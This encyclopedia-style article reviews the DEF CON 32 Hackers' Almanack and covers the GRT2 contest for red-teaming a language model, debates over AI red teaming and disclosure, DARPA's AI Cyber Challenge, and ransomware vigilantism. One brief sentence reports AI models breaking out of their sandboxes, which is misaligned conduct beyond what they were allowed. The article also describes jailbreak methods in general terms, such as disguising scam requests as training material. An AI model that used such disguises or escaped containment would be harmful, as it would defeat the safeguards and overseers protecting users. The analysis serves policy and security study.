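# The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack (2025): the first policy report from DEF CON Franklin

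## What the Hackers' Almanack is, who wrote it and how it was released

*The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* is a 25-page report by DEF CON Franklin. It offers policymakers advice based on findings from DEF CON 32, a hacker conference held in Las Vegas in August 2024. The report came out on 6 February 2025. Its subjects include AI model testing, home-made medicines, insecure modems and voting machines, and whether the law should tolerate people who break into ransomware gangs' computers. A second edition, on DEF CON 33, followed in February 2026.

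### The conference and the project

Jeff Moss founded DEF CON more than thirty years ago. Tens of thousands of people now come to Las Vegas each August for it and the smaller events around it. Much of the activity happens in villages, semi-independent areas that each have their own subject, talks and hands-on work. DEF CON also has more than twenty official contests, such as cracking leaked passwords or building the machine that chills beer fastest. The US Space Force has sponsored a contest to hack a real satellite in orbit. People throughout DEF CON expect proof, so a speaker who claims that a product is insecure has to show the attack working.

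That demand creates a problem because a public demonstration can also teach criminals. The usual answer is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the maker about the flaw and allows time for a fix before publishing. Adam Shostack, a security consultant who wrote the report's appendix on the subject, uses Microsoft's Windows Server as an example. If Moss found a flaw in it and published immediately, every company running the software would be at greater risk, but if he told Microsoft first, those companies could install a patch before attackers learned the details.

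The arrangement depends on the maker responding. Shostack describes a researcher who found in 2024 that a large insurer's benefits site displayed full social security numbers by default and included them in every data export. The researcher told the insurer and the state insurance commissioner, but months later the problems remained. Going to the press might force a repair, but it might also alert thieves before the site was fixed. Shostack does not resolve this dilemma. He also doubts that the practice fits AI well, because a flaw in a model often affects only the organisation running it, in which case a delay protects fewer other people.

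DEF CON Franklin is a joint project of the DEF CON conference and the University of Chicago's Cyber Policy Initiative. Jake Braun, who directs the initiative, announced the project at DEF CON 32, some weeks after leaving the White House, where he had been acting principal deputy national cyber director. The university set up the initiative in 2018, and its first collaboration was free security training for election officials at that year's DEF CON. Braun had also co-founded the conference's Voting Village, where attendees examine election equipment. The Harris School of Public Policy, which houses the initiative, credits him as co-author of the village's reports on DEF CON 25 and 26. The Almanack extends this kind of reporting to the whole conference.

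DEF CON Franklin runs a volunteer task force and publishes a yearly report, and its name suits both tasks. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first volunteer fire department, as The Record notes, and the task force sends volunteer security experts to help public services that cannot afford their own. It had 331 recruits when the Almanack appeared and, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), nearly 450 by August 2026. It began with water utilities because, as Braun told Michigan Public (2025), Chinese hackers were planting malware in them that could shut off the supply during a conflict over Taiwan. Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, pays for much of the volunteer work through his philanthropy. Braun wanted the yearly report to be a modern counterpart, for technology, to Benjamin Franklin's *Poor Richard's Almanack*, which mixed practical information on crops and weather with commentary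 on the issues of the day.

### How the team chose its material

Braun brought a group of his public policy students to Las Vegas. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2024), which relays an interview he gave to The Register, the students moved quickly between villages to look for research and to talk to hackers who might be hard to find later. They asked village heads and speakers to explain their work and to say who was doing the most interesting things there. A small team of DEF CON technologists and student volunteers then analysed the findings and identified the policy implications. In *Inaugural Hackers' Almanack Release (2/6)*, their invitation to the launch, Braun and Moss wrote that the team had "combed through hundreds of talks" as well as village findings.

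Twelve talks made it into the report. One of them is Braun's own, about Franklin's volunteers.

DEF CON Franklin says little about how it selected the work, beyond that it had to be interesting, impactful and innovative. These criteria are a sensible way to find things legislators should hear about, but a poor way to learn how common they are. For example, a successful attack on one brand of electronic lock proves that the attack works on that brand. It doesn't give a failure rate for locks in general, because researchers who fail to open a lock seldom get to present their work. The selection therefore does little harm when the Almanack claims that a particular vulnerability exists, such as one that could have let an outsider take control of a provider's modems. Claims about trends, or about the overall failure of government policy, need a different kind of evidence.

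Twenty people whose talks or villages appear in the report helped to review and edit it. The only featured speakers not listed among them are Kathleen Fisher of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and Braun, who is thanked separately in the acknowledgements. Speakers are well placed to correct misdescriptions of their work, but their review is a weak check on their own exaggerations. The team used company names as the speakers reported them in their talks, and it describes no review by a manufacturer, a regulator or an academic referee.

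The Almanack contains a few errors that an outside reader might have caught. Braun recalls a speech by the Secretary of Homeland Security "at DEF CON", but the footnote links to Alejandro Mayorkas's August 2021 keynote at Black Hat, the commercial conference held the same week. Shostack dates a legal threat by Cisco to 2007 but cites an article from August 2005. The list of online resources has a placeholder instead of a web address for Georgia Tech's discovery of a previously unknown software flaw. None of these errors affects the findings, but they suggest that the team worked fast.

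Braun signs the foreword, Shostack the introduction and the disclosure appendix, and Moss the epilogue. The acknowledgements thank these three along with Paul Chang and Divyansha Sehgal, without explaining what Chang or Sehgal did. Nobody signs the policy takeaways, the recommendations that follow most findings, although these are the part a policymaker is most likely to use. Shostack probably contributed heavily to them. In *The DEF CON 33 Hackers Almanack* (2026), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he mentions having "again" served as editor, which implies that he also edited the first edition, and the ransomware takeaway cites an article of his as the work of "one of the authors". The recommendations are best read as Franklin's, because a speaker who checked the account of a talk was not endorsing the recommendation that follows it.

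### The "New Great Game"

Braun's foreword explains the reason for the Almanack by comparing today's contest over cyberspace to the Great Game, the nineteenth-century rivalry between Britain and Russia for influence over Afghanistan, Iran and Tibet. Braun argues that each empire gained ground only when it allied with local leaders who knew the land and its customs. The West now faces a similar contest with Russia, China and Iran, in his view, and hackers know cyberspace as those leaders knew their land. He concludes that democracies must learn to work with hackers if they want to win.

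Britain's arrangement with Abdur Rahman Khan, whom it recognised as emir of Afghanistan in 1880, fits the pattern well enough, but Russia's advances fit it badly because Russian armies took Khiva in 1873 and Geok Tepe in 1881 by force.

Casting hackers as the locals is a bigger problem. A ruler who controlled a mountain pass could close it to one empire and open it to the other, but nobody controls knowledge of software that way. Russia and China have skilled hackers of their own, and the Almanack's ransomware chapter describes criminal gangs with specialists in everything from writing exploits to negotiating payments. Braun can still fairly claim that a government that ignores its best technical people will do worse than one that listens to them. That claim is more modest than the foreword's, though it may be enough to justify publishing the report.

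The analogy also rests on knowledge of the terrain, and policy takes more than that. A guide can tell a general which pass is under snow, but has no special authority on whether the campaign is worth fighting. Similarly, a researcher who has taken over a modem can tell a legislator with confidence that the protocol behind it is weak. Whether the remedy should be regulation, a subsidy, legal liability or nothing depends on costs, the law and what else the money could buy. The analogy is a good argument for inviting hackers into policy discussions, but a weak one for adopting their remedies. Moss partly concedes this in the epilogue, where he writes that technical experts cannot solve many of these problems alone because social and regulatory interests are at stake.

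Moss and Braun also seem to have somewhat different worries. Braun writes about a struggle between democracies and autocracies and asks hackers to take a side. He argues that they belong with the democracies because they share the Enlightenment's attachment to evidence, tolerance and liberty. Moss complains that market forces have made the internet more centralised, more monitored and more brittle, and that more and more knowledge is being locked away from the public. His complaint has little to do with states. Someone who shares it could be glad to advise a legislature but wary of taking a side in a contest between great powers.

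### What the report contains

The findings run from page 6 to page 20. Three pages cover artificial intelligence, and two cover the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA contest in which AI systems find and repair software flaws. Biohacking, which includes medical devices as well as do-it-yourself medicine, gets four pages, and ransomware gets two. The last four pages, titled "Elsewhere, in the DEF CON Universe", cover seven talks on other subjects: Bluetooth in cars, home modems, building-access systems, electronic lockers, exposed cloud credentials, charging networks for electric vehicles, and Franklin's volunteers. They end with a summary of the Voting Village's work.

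Elections and critical infrastructure therefore have no chapters of their own. This is odd for a project whose co-founder became known at DEF CON for his work on voting machines and whose volunteers protect water supplies. Voting probably has no chapter because the village publishes its own annual report, to which Matt Blaze and Catherine Terranova, who supplied the summary, refer readers for details.

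A full entry has three parts: an overview of what happened, an account of one or more featured talks, and a policy takeaway. The AI chapter instead consists mostly of an essay by Sven Cattell, who leads the AI Village. The takeaways vary in length and in whether they recommend anything. The ransomware takeaway fills more than a page and calls for governments to stop threatening certain vigilantes with prosecution. The one on modems is a short paragraph supporting government action on insecure standards. The takeaway on building-access systems states that vendors must trade security against cost and compatibility, but makes no recommendation. Three items in the miscellany have no takeaway, although Blaze and Terranova firmly recommend, in the text of their item, voting systems that use paper ballots and audits.

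The Almanack's headlines are written to provoke. The AI chapter opens with "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit" and the ransomware chapter with "Governments Failed, So Hackers Step Up." Shostack defends the tone in the introduction. He writes that hackers delight in shocking language, but their community expects demonstrable facts behind it, and extraordinary claims call for extraordinary evidence.

### Release and reception

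Franklin launched the report at a lunch on Pennsylvania Avenue in Washington on 6 February 2025. GovFresh's *DEF CON Franklin to host inaugural release of 'The Hackers' Almanack'* (2025) announced the event two days earlier and said everyone who came would receive a copy. DEF CON Franklin put the text online the same day as the lunch. No public account lists who attended, so it is hard to tell whether the lunch reached lawmakers and their staff or mainly people who already followed DEF CON. Braun also presented the findings on Redefining Cybersecurity, an industry podcast.

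On its final page, the Hackers' Almanack invites policymakers to come to DEF CON, visit the villages and talk to hackers with an open mind. It warns, again in Braun's military language, that democracies will otherwise be "outflanked, outmanned, and outgunned".

The Almanack's connection to Munich comes from its second edition, which DEF CON (2026) announced on 12 February 2026, the opening day of the Munich Cyber Security Conference and the day before the larger Munich Security Conference began. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) used the timing in its release, which opens by saying that world leaders are gathering in Munich while hackers have already mapped the weak points in global security. The release does not mention a presentation at either conference.

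The first edition has no known link to Munich. Its only recorded launch was in Washington, a week before the 2025 cyber conference in Munich on 13 and 14 February. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Munich Cyber Security Conference 2025* (2025), an account from the host's own institute, doesn't mention Braun, Moss or the Almanack, although its guest list includes Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director. Someone may still have handed out copies in Munich, since the list covers only a selection of about 800 guests and the Munich Security Conference (2025) had around 200 official side events of its own.

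No official, agency, bill or hearing is known to have cited the first edition, though a systematic search of congressional and agency records might still find a reference. Government involvement in Franklin's other task is easier to document. On 24 February 2025, less than three weeks after the lunch, the City of Rensselaer (2025), in Indiana, announced that it was joining the project to protect its water system. The city was signing up for free technical help, and its decision does not show that anyone there had read the Almanack.

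## Results from organised contests: testing AI models and using AI to repair software

The Almanack's first two chapters draw on contests rather than talks. Contests can provide better evidence because the organisers see failed attempts as well as successful ones. At DEF CON 32, attendees competed to find flaws in a language model, and AI systems competed to find and repair flaws in ordinary software.

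### The second Generative Red Team

The AI Village ran the language-model contest, Generative Red Team 2 (GRT2), over two days from 9 August 2024. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened for harmful requests and answers. The fullest account is *To Err is AI*, by McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024). Most of them worked for the organisations that built the model or judged the entries, and Sven Cattell of the AI Village is a co-author.

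Participants had to show that the model departed from its model card, the document describing its purpose and performance. The organisers had deliberately written a card with exaggerated claims. According to the card, OLMo was meant to support every common use of a language model, and WildGuard was meant to prevent harmful uses. The judges assessed whether each reported problem mattered, was supported by the data and contradicted the card.

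The contest drew 495 people, who submitted 200 reports. DEF CON Franklin says 48 people shared $7,850 in bounties, while McGregor and colleagues give the total as $7,400. Neither explains the difference. By Franklin's total, winners averaged about $164, but one security engineer earned $2,350 and the other 47 averaged about $117. Roughly nine participants in ten won nothing.

The engineer first submitted single prompts that got OLMo to produce something harmful. The judges rejected these because the model behaves somewhat randomly, so one bad answer may be chance. During the first day they began offering $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. People then began mass-producing jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past the safeguards, so the judges stopped paying $50 for those. The engineer was annoyed, but after several conversations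 with the judges he won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He is probably the top earner who, according to Franklin, had never heard of model evaluations before the event.

While reading the reports, the judges also discovered a mistake in their own set-up. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent OLMo an instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow, instead of blocking the answer. Many of the reports therefore reflected how the organisers had connected the two models, so GRT2 is a poor measure of how secure either model was.

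The contest is more useful as a trial of a reporting process, and its results there are mildly encouraging. Some newcomers learned to write good reports within two days, but they needed a lot of in-person help, and the judges had to consult people who knew about law as well as AI. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. A company with millions of users could not provide this much help and review with a setup as small as the contest's.

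### Cattell's argument

Cattell's essay begins with the confusion over what "red teaming" means. Governments ask companies to red team their models before release, but the companies mostly run evaluations, which are repeatable tests on a defined set of tasks. The requirement loses much of its point because evaluations can only look for problems somebody has already thought of, and red teaming in the older sense is meant to find the others.

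A real red team would face a further difficulty, since nobody can say what counts as a flaw until the developer has documented the model's intended uses. At GRT2, a policy researcher noticed that the promise in OLMo's model card to support all common uses seemed to include legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The organisers then changed the card to exclude legal advice. Another Allen Institute document had already excluded it, but the participants had not received that document, which supports Cattell's complaint that documentation is fragmented. The fix was modest, because it changed the card but not the model, and the people most likely to file legal briefs citing invented cases are unlikely to read model cards.

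Cattell argues that any team, however good, will miss some uses of its model, and that even the largest companies cannot afford test data for all of them. Software companies handle the same problem with disclosure programmes and bug bounties, which let outsiders report what the company missed. Cattell wants AI companies to do likewise, but to accept reports of flaws in their evaluations as well as in their models. He also wants each report to include statistical proof that a safeguard fails too easily in a use the documentation covers. The aim is to make each break "expensive and short lived", since he doesn't expect safeguards to hold every time.

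To see why the statistics matter, suppose a model card states that the model will refuse at least 95% of requests for fraudulent emails, however the user phrases them. A tester who finds one prompt that works has shown very little, because the claim allows for one failure in twenty. If the model refuses exactly 95% of requests, the card is accurate, yet a tester who tries 50 independent prompts has about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92).

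Now suppose she picks one disguise in advance, presenting every request as staff training material, and tries it on 200 requests. The model complies with 60, a failure rate of 30% (95% confidence interval roughly 24% to 37%), which is above the card's 5% limit. In her report, she would quote the promise, describe the disguise and attach all 200 exchanges so that the developer could rerun the test after attempting a fix.

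The developer could still object that some firms write fake scam emails to train their staff. GRT2's judges had similar arguments, because whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on what the user wanted it for. People have to decide whether a model should do something, even when statistics show how often it does it.

Cattell also writes that attendees created better evaluations for security topics than the existing ones. Neither his essay nor the paper includes a side-by-side comparison, so this is best treated as an organiser's impression.

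### Disclosure or design

The policy takeaway after the essay differs from Cattell's approach. Cattell expects flaws to keep appearing and wants companies to deal with them quickly, whereas the takeaway endorses "secure by design", the principle that makers should prevent whole classes of flaw when they build a product. Although a disclosure programme is an orderly form of penetrating and patching, the executive summary calls for moving beyond "penetrate and patch".

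A country can do both, as it does with car design and recalls, but they require different laws: one would oblige AI companies to accept and answer reports from outsiders, and the other would regulate how they build models. A small dispute over medical devices shows the difference. Cattell likes the American rules because, as he describes them, they ask for vague "best efforts" before release and are detailed about disclosure. But according to the takeaway, the Food and Drug Administration has 48 pages of guidance on cybersecurity before release, much of it about design.

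In its takeaway, the Almanack also calls for better foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath AI products. It suggests that companies may prefer to talk about complete systems because they want to keep their training methods secret. GRT2, however, supports a focus on complete systems, because the most instructive fault found there was in the connection between two models. McGregor and colleagues conclude that developers should document how the whole system performs.

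Shostack's doubt about coordinated disclosure for AI makes sense for a chatbot that one company hosts, because the company can change it for everyone at once without customers having to install a patch. His reasoning is less convincing for OLMo, which anyone can download, because old copies stay in use after a better version appears. Some attacks also work on other models, and publishing those early could hurt companies that never received the report.

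The Almanack is vague about what secure by design would require of a language model. The most concrete suggestion is "allowlisting", which McGregor and colleagues discuss in their paper. A developer would list the uses for which it has evidence of safety and treat all others as unsupported, instead of advertising a model for everything and excluding uses as they go wrong. McGregor and colleagues expect a mixture of the two approaches to work best.

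### The headline and the press

The heading "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit" is the Almanack's, and the phrase does not appear in the printed excerpt from Cattell. Goldman (2025), in her Fortune newsletter *AI security risks are in the spotlight*, nevertheless attributed "B.S." to him. He may not object much, since he complained in the abstract of another talk that August, collected by the newsletter tl;dr sec, that many self-described AI red teamers were protecting brands or testing for bias.

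Braun explained the headline in May 2026, on the Forcepoint podcast episode *Bridging Hackers and Government*, by saying that nobody could define what they were red teaming, whether the app, the data centre, the model's weights or its training data. This is a fair complaint about a badly defined term, but it is a much weaker claim than the headline. The tests recommended in the takeaway itself still include red-team attacks.

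The chapter's subtitle mentions the emergence of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025. GRT2 took place five months earlier and tested a different model, so its results are not evidence about DeepSeek. The team presumably added the name because DeepSeek was in the news when the report was being finished.

The press mostly relayed the argument. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) led with the need for a fundamental overhaul and highlighted Cattell's point about "unknown unknowns". Readers of Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* debated it more vigorously. One argued that nearly all the flaws in AI products are familiar web flaws, which existing methods cover. Another replied that red teamers are trying to make a model ignore its safety training, which the familiar categories don't cover. A third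 wanted software built without vulnerabilities, as in aviation, a view close to the Almanack's own takeaway.

### What red teaming is good for

Meta's AI red team presented its work on the company's Llama 3 models at the same conference, according to tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from DEF CON 2024*. Such a team can see parts of the system that outsiders can't, and it can attack a model before it is released and can hurt users, whereas a disclosure programme operates mostly after release.

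Red teaming also suits cases where a single failure is serious. GRT2's judges were right to want a failure rate for rude or misleading answers, but requiring statistical proof for every report would be a mistake. If a model gives a stranger working instructions for a nerve agent even once, the developer should not wait for a sample of 200 before acting.

The stronger criticism of red teaming is that its results can seldom be compared. HackerOne's *DEF CON 33*, written by a company that sells such testing, describes a presentation by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The presenters set out the choices a red team makes, including the testers' expertise, the time they have, the version of the model and the definition of success. They argued for a common vocabulary and reporting standards, because without them results remain isolated anecdotes. These changes would address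 much of Cattell's complaint without abandoning red teaming.

### CVE as a model for AI

The Almanack says AI testing needs the kind of integration that CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) brought to software security from 1999. CVE is a public catalogue that gives each known flaw an identifier, so researchers, manufacturers and customers can be sure they are discussing the same one. A separate system scores severity, although Axios described CVE as a severity rating. McGregor and colleagues want a similar public database of AI flaws. Goldman reported that when the Almanack came out, there was no such database for language models and no established way to report a model's unexpected behaviour.

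AI flaws would be harder to catalogue than software flaws. A software flaw is usually in particular lines of code in particular versions, and a patch removes it. A jailbreak works some of the time, can be reworded endlessly and may come back when the developer retrains the model. Someone would have to decide when two jailbreaks are the same flaw, and the GRT2 judges already found it a burden to remove duplicates from 200 reports. A catalogue of cases where a model contradicts a specific statement in its model card looks more workable than a catalogue of prompts.

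In April 2025, less than ten weeks after the Almanack's release, MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, warned that federal funding for the catalogue was about to lapse. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract hours before it expired, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) recounts. The extension lasted 11 months. By March 2026, CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites sources who said that CVE now had a protected line in CISA's budget.

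In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* on a plan in Congress to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning against rules too rigid for the programme to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). None of this makes a shared catalogue a bad idea, but anyone who copies CVE for AI should also ask who will pay for it and what happens if its only sponsor loses interest.

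### The second edition's call for standards bodies

The DEF CON 33 edition takes a different position. Its release, from the University of Chicago Harris Cyber Policy Initiative (2026), dismisses global standards for AI red teaming as "largely performative" and calls for trusted, non-governmental bodies to set standards. Braun told Forcepoint that the draft headline was that AI red teaming was still bullshit, but AI was now winning hacking competitions. They dropped it because Moss found it too confusing.

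In the interview, Braun says he wants industry, government, academics and hackers to agree on a short list of controls. He prefers the 18 that the Center for Internet Security publishes for ordinary systems to the more complicated framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Courts could then hold companies liable for ignoring accepted practice. Government would take part, so "non-governmental" presumably means that no government would be in charge.

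But somebody has to know what works before they can write a list of best practices, and Braun says in the same interview that he doubts AI companies have any idea how to secure their models. If he is right, a list written now could produce more of the performative compliance he objects to. Cattell's approach has an advantage because a disclosure programme can start before anyone knows the right controls, and it may help to discover them.

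Either approach would also have to cover more than GRT2, whose participants examined what a chatbot wrote in reply to a prompt. *How AI anxieties dominated the summer's big cybersecurity conference* (Geller, 2026) reports that people at Black Hat in August 2026 were discussing OpenAI and Anthropic models that had broken out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. A model card for such a system would need to cover the actions it may take as well as the text it may write.

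### The AI Cyber Challenge

In the other contest, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, teams built AI systems to find and fix flaws that the organisers had planted in software. The systems combined language models with established program-analysis tools. In the semifinal at DEF CON 32, they found 22 different planted flaws and fixed 15 of them, 11 in software written in C and four in Java.

They repaired about two-thirds of the 22 flaws they found. The number of planted flaws had not been disclosed when the Almanack appeared, so it was unclear how many they had missed. Finding 22 would be a superb result if there were 25 flaws but a poor one if there were 200. The Almanack also gives no count of false alarms, which matter a great deal to the people who have to read the reports.

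The chapter's heading claims only that AI can find flaws and help to fix them. The best evidence for this is a previously unknown flaw, not planted by anyone, that Georgia Tech's team found in SQLite, a database engine built into a vast number of phones and browsers. Years of audits had missed it. SQLite's developers released a fix in about a week, and the work prompted Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, to look into the techniques.

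Kathleen Fisher of DARPA argued for such tools in her talk. She cited a survey by Synopsys, a company that sold code-scanning tools, in which 84% of codebases contained at least one known vulnerability in open-source code. The figure supports her argument less than it seems to, because these flaws were already known and in many cases the owners hadn't installed the fix. Discovering new flaws adds to their backlog, so a system that also writes and tests repairs would help more, if somebody installs them.

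A second DARPA project, TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), is meant to avoid the backlog. A program in C can read or write memory outside the space set aside for it, and attackers have exploited such errors for decades. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could do this, unless the programmer deliberately switches the checks off. TRACTOR combines language models with program analysis to automate much of the translation. If it works and developers accept the result, whole classes of flaw will disappear without anyone having to find each one. Mistakes in a program's logic would remain, because a faithful translation copies them too.

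The Almanack treats the Cyber Challenge as the red-team approach to software and TRACTOR as the design approach. It asks, "Where is the TRACTOR of AI?", but does not answer. An exact equivalent seems unlikely, because memory errors are defined precisely enough for a compiler to check for them, while GRT2's judges could not always agree on what made an answer harmful.

Something similar may be possible for the system around a model. One Slashdot commenter pointed out that developers should not give a model data that the current user has no right to see and then rely on an instruction to keep it secret. Following that rule removes a class of flaw by design, because no prompt can extract data the model was never given, though it does nothing about bad legal advice.

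Finding flaws has meanwhile become much easier. In the Cyber Challenge final, at DEF CON 33 in August 2025, the systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, according to ArcherPoint's *Access Everywhere*. That repair rate of about 80% was up from 68% in the semifinal, though the tasks differed. The systems also found 18 real flaws, compared with the one the Almanack reports from the semifinal. Team Atlanta, which included Georgia Tech and Samsung Research, won the $4 million first prize.

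A year later, the difficulty was keeping up with the number of known flaws. Starks's *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (2026) reported in September on the agency's plan to improve the quality of CVE records as their number surged. Outside experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released baseline figures for measuring improvement. According to SiliconANGLE's *Safer software construction counters AI-driven threats* (2026), AI is ending the scarcity of known flaws and pushing security teams from patching towards safer construction. The Almanack's preference for design over repair looks better justified for ordinary software than it did in 2025, because AI systems can now find flaws faster than many organisations can install the fixes.

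## Results from individual talks: disrupting ransomware gangs and making medicines at home

The Almanack's two boldest proposals, that governments should tolerate some vigilantes and that aid groups should learn about home-made drugs, rest mainly on talks. Unlike the organisers of a contest, who see everyone who tried, the audience at a talk hears from one person who succeeded. A sound demonstration proves that someone with that person's skill succeeded at least once. It doesn't show how many other attempts failed, what would happen if less careful people copied the method or, in the case of a medicine, whether the product is safe to swallow.

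### What Vangelis Stykas did

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's network, encrypt its files and demand payment for the key. They need websites, including panels where members manage attacks and negotiate with victims. Stykas, a security researcher and the chief technology officer of Atropos.ai, looked for flaws in those sites. According to DEF CON Franklin, he read gangs' internal messages, passed decryption keys to victims and stopped an attack on four companies.

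Apostol (2024), in *Security Flaws of Ransomware Leak Sites Help Six Companies Avoid Paying*, reported that Stykas set out to examine more than 100 ransomware and extortion groups. TechRadar's *Ransomware firms had some basic security flaws* said he found useful flaws in "at least three" of them, and SC Magazine named Everest, BlackCat and Mallox. Some of the flaws were basic, such as an unchanged default password. Two small businesses got their decryption keys without paying, and four cryptocurrency companies received a warning before the gang could encrypt their files.

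Three gangs in a hundred is a success rate of about 3%. Franklin omits this figure, which policymakers would need to judge whether the method could work on a larger scale. The rate may fall, because gangs that hear about the talk can change their passwords.

The press accounts repeat a TechCrunch report by Zack Whittaker (quoted in Dissent, 2024, *Security bugs in ransomware leak sites helped save six companies*) that relied on what Stykas said, so they don't independently confirm the story. Franklin goes further, crediting him with a big financial hit against BlackCat and with stopping widespread cryptocurrency scams, but gives no sum for either. The second claim may be a garbled version of the warnings to the four cryptocurrency companies.

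In his abstract, DEF CON's *Behind Enemy Lines* (2024), Stykas describes "proactive offense" against the gangs' panels and promises to show how to gain unauthorised access to them. Franklin reproduces much of the passage but changes the phrase to "proactive defense". This change matters more because the main thing a legislator would have to decide is whether such work counts as defence.

### The argument for vigilantes

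Franklin argues that governments have failed to protect society from ransomware, partly because many of the criminals live in countries that will never extradite them. Stykas disrupted ransomware gangs with far less money than they had. Franklin therefore argues that governments should consider his "quasi-vigilante" approach, stop threatening hackers like him with prosecution and help them, for instance by telling them which systems to leave alone.

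The same takeaway contains a good argument against the proposal. A "cowboy hacker" at some company might attack a computer that turns out to belong to a foreign state, and that state might blame the US government. Franklin replies that Stykas did something more nuanced than hacking back, but doesn't explain the difference. It may be that he copied information and warned people but destroyed nothing. That would be a reasonable distinction, although a state that discovers an intruder can't immediately tell whether the intruder plans to copy information or do damage.

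Franklin hopes that vigilantes can develop norms, as security researchers did for coordinated disclosure. The comparison is weak because a researcher who reports a flaw and a manufacturer who fixes it usually both want customers to be safe. A gang has no such interest, and other people can get hurt. Suppose police have spent months watching a gang's server when a vigilante breaks in to copy the decryption keys. The gang notices and moves, and the police lose their case. Police could give vigilantes a list of systems to avoid, but anyone who obtained the list would learn where the police were looking.

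Governments would also have to decide whom to trust. Krebs on Security's *Dutch Police Arrest ‘Reformed’ Hacker in Shiny Hunters Investigation* (2026) describes a man who volunteered for a Dutch non-profit that reports security flaws while secretly extorting companies. A court convicted him in 2023, and police arrested him again in September 2026 on suspicion of helping the group ShinyHunters. In the days after the arrest, its remaining members stole data from the FBI and extorted Cl0p, a Russian ransomware gang. So breaking into a gang's computers doesn't prove that a hacker has good intentions, and action against criminals can provoke more crime.

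Victims can also struggle to judge the people who help them, because they can't easily tell where a working key came from. In November 2026, Krebs on Security's *CTO of ‘RansomwareHelp’ Indicted for Wire Fraud* (2026) reported on a Florida company that advertised cryptographic tools with a success rate above 99%. Prosecutors allege that it secretly paid the gangs for keys and charged its customers a markup. The FBI caught it by posing as both the victim and the gang. Nobody has accused Stykas of anything similar.

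### Whether governments have failed

Franklin correctly complains that nobody has an authoritative count of ransomware incidents, but this weakens its own claim of failure. Academics, security companies and the US health department each keep partial lists, and none allows a fair comparison between industries. Franklin concludes that it can be hard to tell whether attacks are rising or falling, which would also make it hard to tell whether government policy is working.

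The takeaway mentions one official success, the recovery of $2.3 million of the ransom that Colonial Pipeline paid in 2021. It omits two much larger operations from the months before DEF CON 32. In December 2023, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had infiltrated BlackCat and offered a decryption tool to more than 500 victims, sparing some of them ransom demands totaling about $68 million. An informant had given the FBI access to the panel that the gang's partners used, the same sort of weak point that Stykas attacked at several gangs, including BlackCat. In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency led an operation that seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang, and recovered more than 1,000 decryption keys.

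Both operations succeeded only in part. LockBit put up a new site within a week. BlackCat's partners attacked Change Healthcare, an American medical payments processor, and collected $22 million before the gang disappeared with the money. Members of broken-up gangs also regroup. The FBI seized the Dispossessor gang's servers just after DEF CON 32, and Risky Biz News' *FBI seizes Dispossessor ransomware servers* traces the gang's origins to people who had worked for larger gangs before the recent turmoil.

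Ransom payments still fell. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. It published the 2024 figure on 5 February 2025, the day before the release of the Almanack, which states that ransomware brings in over $1 billion a year. Chainalysis later raised the 2024 figure to $892 million and estimated 2025 payments at about $820 million, 8% lower, according to TodayOnChain's *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks*. The second fall is uncertain, because if the 2025 estimate is raised by as much as the 2024 one was, it will slightly exceed the 2024 figure.

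The number of attacks, however, rose. Gangs claimed about 50% more victims in 2025. They have reasons to exaggerate, but even a smaller rise would mean more hospitals and councils with locked files, whether or not they paid. Only 28% of ransoms were paid that year, a record low, but Bashir (2026) reports a 368% rise in the median payment.

Chainalysis credits better responses by victims for part of the gap. It also says sanctions and takedowns have raised the gangs' costs, according to Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Ransomware Payments Dip Slightly but Remain Relatively Stable*. "Failed" is therefore too strong, because governments have probably made ransomware less profitable, though they haven't stopped it. The FBI also offered help to hundreds of BlackCat's victims, while Stykas helped six companies in all.

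The takeaway has easier ideas that deserved more space, and testing them wouldn't require breaking into anything. It cites Shostack's argument that Microsoft could make ransomware less effective by limiting how fast a program can change files in Windows, and suggests a contest to find other defences.

### The law on hacking back in 2026

American companies have long been unable to hack back legally, according to *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, with no exception for computers that belong to criminals. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but it meant people who test products to make them safer. Copying a gang's keys would be hard to fit under that policy.

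On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), under which vetted American companies may spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their systems under contract to the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. Officials must approve each operation in writing. They can require a company to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. A company that strays onto an American's computer must stop and report it.

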